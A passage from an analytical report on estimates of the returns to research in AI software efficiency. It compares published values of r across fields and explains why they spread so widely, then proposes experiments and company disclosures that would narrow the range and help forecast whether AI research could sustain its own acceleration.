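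He then calculated how much the uncertainty would shrink if one input were known exactly. Each simulation counts as 1 if progress accelerates and 0 if it doesn't. With an even split between the two, the variance is 0.25. If researchers learned the true rate of efficiency progress, the variance would fall by 45% on average. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest of the variance depends on combinations of efficiency progress and the other inputs. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

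The 45% depends partly on how wide Tadepalli made each range. The range for the rate of efficiency progress runs from 0.42 to 2.02 log points, a nearly fivefold difference, while the range for growth in research effort spans less than a twofold difference.

His range for efficiency may also be too narrow, because it averages the uncertainty reported within each of the four sources but leaves out the disagreement between them. The estimate of 0.09 for gains that don't depend on scale is far below the range. If that were the true rate on fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1, and better data on the other five inputs would hardly matter.

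## Why the estimates spread so widely

Published values of r for software run from about 0.8 to 4. The table lists each value with its method and its measures of efficiency and research effort. Tadepalli calculated the fitted interval for chess from its standard error.

| Field | Efficiency measure | Effort measure | Method | Central r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo converted to computing | Tests per day | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) | Erdil and colleagues |
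| Chess | Elo converted to computing | Tests per day | Growth ratio | 2.4 | None | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Assumed equal to Moore's law | Authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Solving time | Authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Game frames | Authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
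| Computer vision | Training computing | Authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Training computing | Papers | Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Training computing | Papers | Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Training computing | OpenAI's staff and computing | Growth ratio | 0.96 | None | Ho and Whitfill |
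| Language models | Training computing | Leading companies' staff and computing | Growth ratio | 1.0 | None | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language models | Training computing | Labor and computing, weighted by judgment | Growth ratio | 1.5 | None | Greenblatt |
| AI models | Mostly the cost of running them | Staff at leading companies | Growth ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Tadepalli |
| Algorithms in general | Speed on large datasets | Programmers and graduates | Growth ratio | 4 | None | Eth and Davidson |
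| AI software | Several | Several | Judgment | None | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software on fixed hardware | Vision estimate, adjusted | Vision estimate, adjusted | Judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI software in GATE | Several | Several | Rounded from earlier estimates | 1.25 | 0.4–4 | Epoch AI |

The table has fewer independent measurements than rows. Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate of 1.44, and Epoch AI's 1.25 is a rough average of earlier figures. The four estimates for language models all seem to be based on efficiency growth of roughly threefold a year, so their range, from 0.96 to 1.89, comes mainly from different ways of counting research effort.

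### Whether the fields really differ

The returns to research may differ between fields. For example, r should be lower where programs are already close to their theoretical best. The fairest comparison is between the four fields for which Erdil and colleagues counted authors and used the same Bayesian method. Leaving out SAT solvers, whose rate of progress they assumed, the medians range from 1.08 to 1.58, so the highest is only about 1.5 times the lowest.

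The intervals are too wide to confirm even this difference. Any r between 1.28 and 2.09 lies inside all six Bayesian intervals in the table, so a single value could fit SAT solvers, linear programming, reinforcement learning, vision and language models. The fitted interval for chess ends lower, at 1.12, but it assumes that each doubling of computing adds 99 Elo points. If a doubling added 70 points, the interval would run from about 0.75 to 1.6.

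The fields may still differ, since a twofold difference could easily go undetected with intervals this wide. But estimates for a single field vary just as much. In vision, uncertainty in the doubling time alone (a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months) allows any r from 0.5 to 3.7.

### Efficiency on different scales

Part of the spread comes from measuring efficiency in different units. The threshold of 1 applies to a feedback loop only if efficiency means how many AI researchers a fixed set of computers can run. The reinforcement-learning estimate of 1.58 is based on efficiency measured in game frames, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 mostly reflects the cost of running a model, so both could be right.

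The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about research productivity, as Guzey and colleagues show with computer chips. In 2014 the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher had therefore become about 64,000 times as productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but only one-eighteenth as productive if it adds a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues chose the percentage, which they call a convenient definition.

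Even when analysts agree on a scale for efficiency, they have to infer its value from other data, as they do with national productivity. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese productivity growth since 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one close to zero. The gap comes largely from different estimates of Chinese output in 1978. With the same count of researchers, the first growth estimate would give a substantial r and the second an r of about zero.

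### Six values of r for language models

The grid below shows three published rates of efficiency growth for language models, each divided by two published rates of growth in research effort. The threefold rate is based on how well models predict text, the sixfold rate on benchmark scores, and the 16-fold rate on how quickly developers can match an earlier model with less computing. Research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year if we count staff at leading companies, and by 1.15 if we combine OpenAI's staff and computing.

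| Yearly efficiency growth | r with staff only (0.86) | r with staff and computing (1.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (1.10 log points) | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold (1.79 log points) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 16-fold (2.77 log points) | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The results range from about 1 to over 3, before we allow for statistical error in the growth rates. The choice of efficiency rate changes r by a factor of 2.5, and the choice of effort rate by a factor of 1.3. This fits with Tadepalli's finding that efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variance in his simulations.

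The two faster efficiency rates match the period of the effort data better than the threefold rate does, but the 16-fold rate measures catch-up progress.

These differences can change a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 to calculate how useful AI would have to be in research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. Their condition is

$$r \times 6.5 \times u > 1,$$

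where u is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on Epoch AI's capability index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained per log point of training efficiency. With r = 1, u has to be at least 15%.

They estimate that u has been at most about 9% and conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. The 9% comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's staff, over the 16 points between a Claude model of early 2025 and a recent one. With an r of 2.1, u would need to be only about 7%, so the reported gain would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would make u about 4%, which is too low even with an r of 3.2.

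### Too few measurements

The statistical method matters most for chess, where dividing the growth rates gives nearly three times the fitted value. The other fields have too little data to test one method against another. The Jones law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so solving for them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more if the model includes random noise. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only average growth rates, each equivalent to two measurements.

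Even with plenty of data, the estimates depend on how the model treats luck. One version assumes that luck is independent for each unit of research, while another assumes that everyone working at the same time shares the same luck. The two versions differ only in how random variation grows with effort, but Erdil and colleagues report that this substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. They say that theory does little to settle which version is right, so the choice has to be based on the data.

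### Sixty-seven years of data worth about three

A long record doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Bloom and colleagues have data on the American economy for every year from 1948 to 2014. They measure progress by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labor and capital.

Research effort and productivity rose together for most of the period, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes λ and β hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb for how much information about the separate exponents remains when two series have a correlation of ρ:

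$$n_{\text{effective}} = n(1-\rho^2) = 67 \times (1-0.974^2) \approx 3.4.$$

As a result, the standard errors of λ and β are more than four times as large as they would be without the correlation.

Fitting the Jones law to these data gave a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51), so r, the ratio λ/β, is about 0.25. Bloom and colleagues had reported a β of about 3.1, which implies an r of 0.32, but they assumed that λ was 1.

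The value of 0.25 is precise only if we assume that research effort speeds progress. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and in six of them λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. With those six included, the standard error of r was 17.4, because dividing one very uncertain number by another can produce enormous values. Without them, it was 0.056.

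The data can't confirm that assumption, because the test for any influence of research effort gave a p-value of 0.13. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes the number of researchers drove American productivity growth must have other reasons to.

There are good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, since new technology plainly comes from research. But a test with little independent information would often miss a real effect. Productivity may also be a poor measure of what researchers achieve. Guzey and colleagues point out that American productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. If recessions and other economic changes move productivity this much, they could hide the effect of research. Guzey and colleagues go further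 and conclude that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation.

The data on language models have a similar problem and cover a much shorter period. Staff, computing and efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time, so the ratio of their growth rates gives a plausible r without showing which input mattered, or whether any did.

### Effort that follows success

Endogeneity, in which progress itself drives research effort, also occurs outside chess. Investors put money into AI companies after impressive results, and students choose fields that seem to be advancing quickly. If a field becomes more promising for some outside reason, efficiency and effort rise together, and the estimate of λ is too high. But if a company hires more researchers because progress has stalled, effort rises while progress is slow, which can make the estimate too low.

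In an extreme case, a growth ratio depends only on how funders behave, not on the returns to research. Suppose funders always raise research effort half as fast as efficiency improves. Dividing the growth rates then gives an r of 2, whatever the true value is. If the true exponents are λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, the true r is 1.25. Efficiency growth would then slow by about 8% with each doubling of efficiency, which would be hard to notice in a few years of noisy data.

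The remedy is an instrument, which is something that affects progress only through research effort. A chip shortage wouldn't work for language models if it forced companies to train smaller models as well as run fewer experiments. Many new methods save more computing in larger runs, so training smaller models would itself reduce measured progress. A sudden change in visa rules might affect only the supply of researchers, but it would provide just one event to study, and some of the affected researchers would do similar work abroad.

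For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found no instrument that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming that effort doesn't respond to progress. An instrument would help even less with the American data, because removing bias this way usually makes estimates noisier, and the American estimates are already too noisy to show an effect.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

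Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose randomized computing budgets, scaling studies and tests of the role of data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments and list figures that AI companies could publish.

| Proposal | Cause of spread it would reduce | Status |
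|---|---|---|
| Give research teams random amounts of computing and labor | Weights on the inputs, and effort that follows success | Still a request in September 2026 |
| Train models with old and new methods at several sizes | Efficiency growth on fixed hardware | Done with small models |
| Train models with old and new data | Efficiency gains that come from data | No full test among the studies covered here |
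| Publish the computing used to train models since 2024 | Efficiency growth | Still a request in September 2026 |
| Publish staff numbers by role and seniority | Growth in research labor | Still a request in September 2026 |
| Publish research spending on each input over time | Growth and weights of the inputs | Partial figures only |

In a randomized trial, a company might choose half of its research teams by lottery and double their computing for three months. The lottery ensures that promising projects are no more likely than others to get the extra computing, so any difference in progress should come from the computing itself. Varying the number of researchers as well would show how easily labor can replace experiments.

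Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. One of their cheaper suggestions is to use AI agents instead of human researchers. That version may be more useful for forecasting a feedback loop, because the forecast is about labor done by AI agents.

A three-month trial wouldn't estimate r by itself. It could measure λ, but efficiency would change too little in that time to show how quickly improvements get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues show that an analyst who knows λ can get β from efficiency at three dates and a record of effort, without assuming steady growth. Write A₀, A₁ and A₂ for efficiency at dates t₀, t₁ and t₂. Then

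$$\frac{(A_2/A_0)^{\beta}-1}{(A_1/A_0)^{\beta}-1} = \frac{\int_{t_0}^{t_2} I^{\lambda}\,dt}{\int_{t_0}^{t_1} I^{\lambda}\,dt}.$$

For example, suppose a program becomes four times as efficient after one year and nine times as efficient after two, and the team doubles in size at the end of the first year. The right-hand side is then 1 + 2^λ. If a trial found that λ was 1, β would be about 1.18 and r about 0.84. If it found that λ was 0.5, the same history would give a β of about 0.84 and an r of about 0.60.

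Scaling studies address the efficiency measure, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran theirs on small models and had to extrapolate to the size of leading ones. Ho and Whitfill note that testing a method at that size takes as much computing as a leading company's training run, so very few organizations could do it.

To test the role of data, researchers could train four models with the same amount of compute, one for each combination of old or new methods and old or new training data. Comparing them would show how much of the improvement came from each change, and whether the new methods work only with the new data. Ho and Whitfill say runaway progress could be less likely if most gains came from data.

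### Figures that companies could publish

Some of the uncertainty exists only because companies keep basic figures private. Publishing the amount of computing used to train models since 2024 would help show which row of the grid is right. If efficiency growth were sixfold a year, the range of values in the grid would narrow from 0.96–3.2 to 1.6–2.1.

Staff numbers by role would help with the columns. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for numbers by seniority, so analysts could count junior and senior researchers as separate inputs.

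They also ask companies for their annual spending on experiments, on running AI research assistants, and on research in total. Companies would need to publish a price index covering both wages and computing so that this spending could be converted into real effort.

These figures would improve the growth ratio without separating λ from β or showing whether effort caused progress. Even a reliable estimate of r for today's companies might not apply to fully automated research. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones law sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts almost instant progress from an enormous number of AI researchers. But those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested a version in which the current level of software limits the progress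 that extra research can produce at once, but its parameters are harder to estimate than those of the Jones law.
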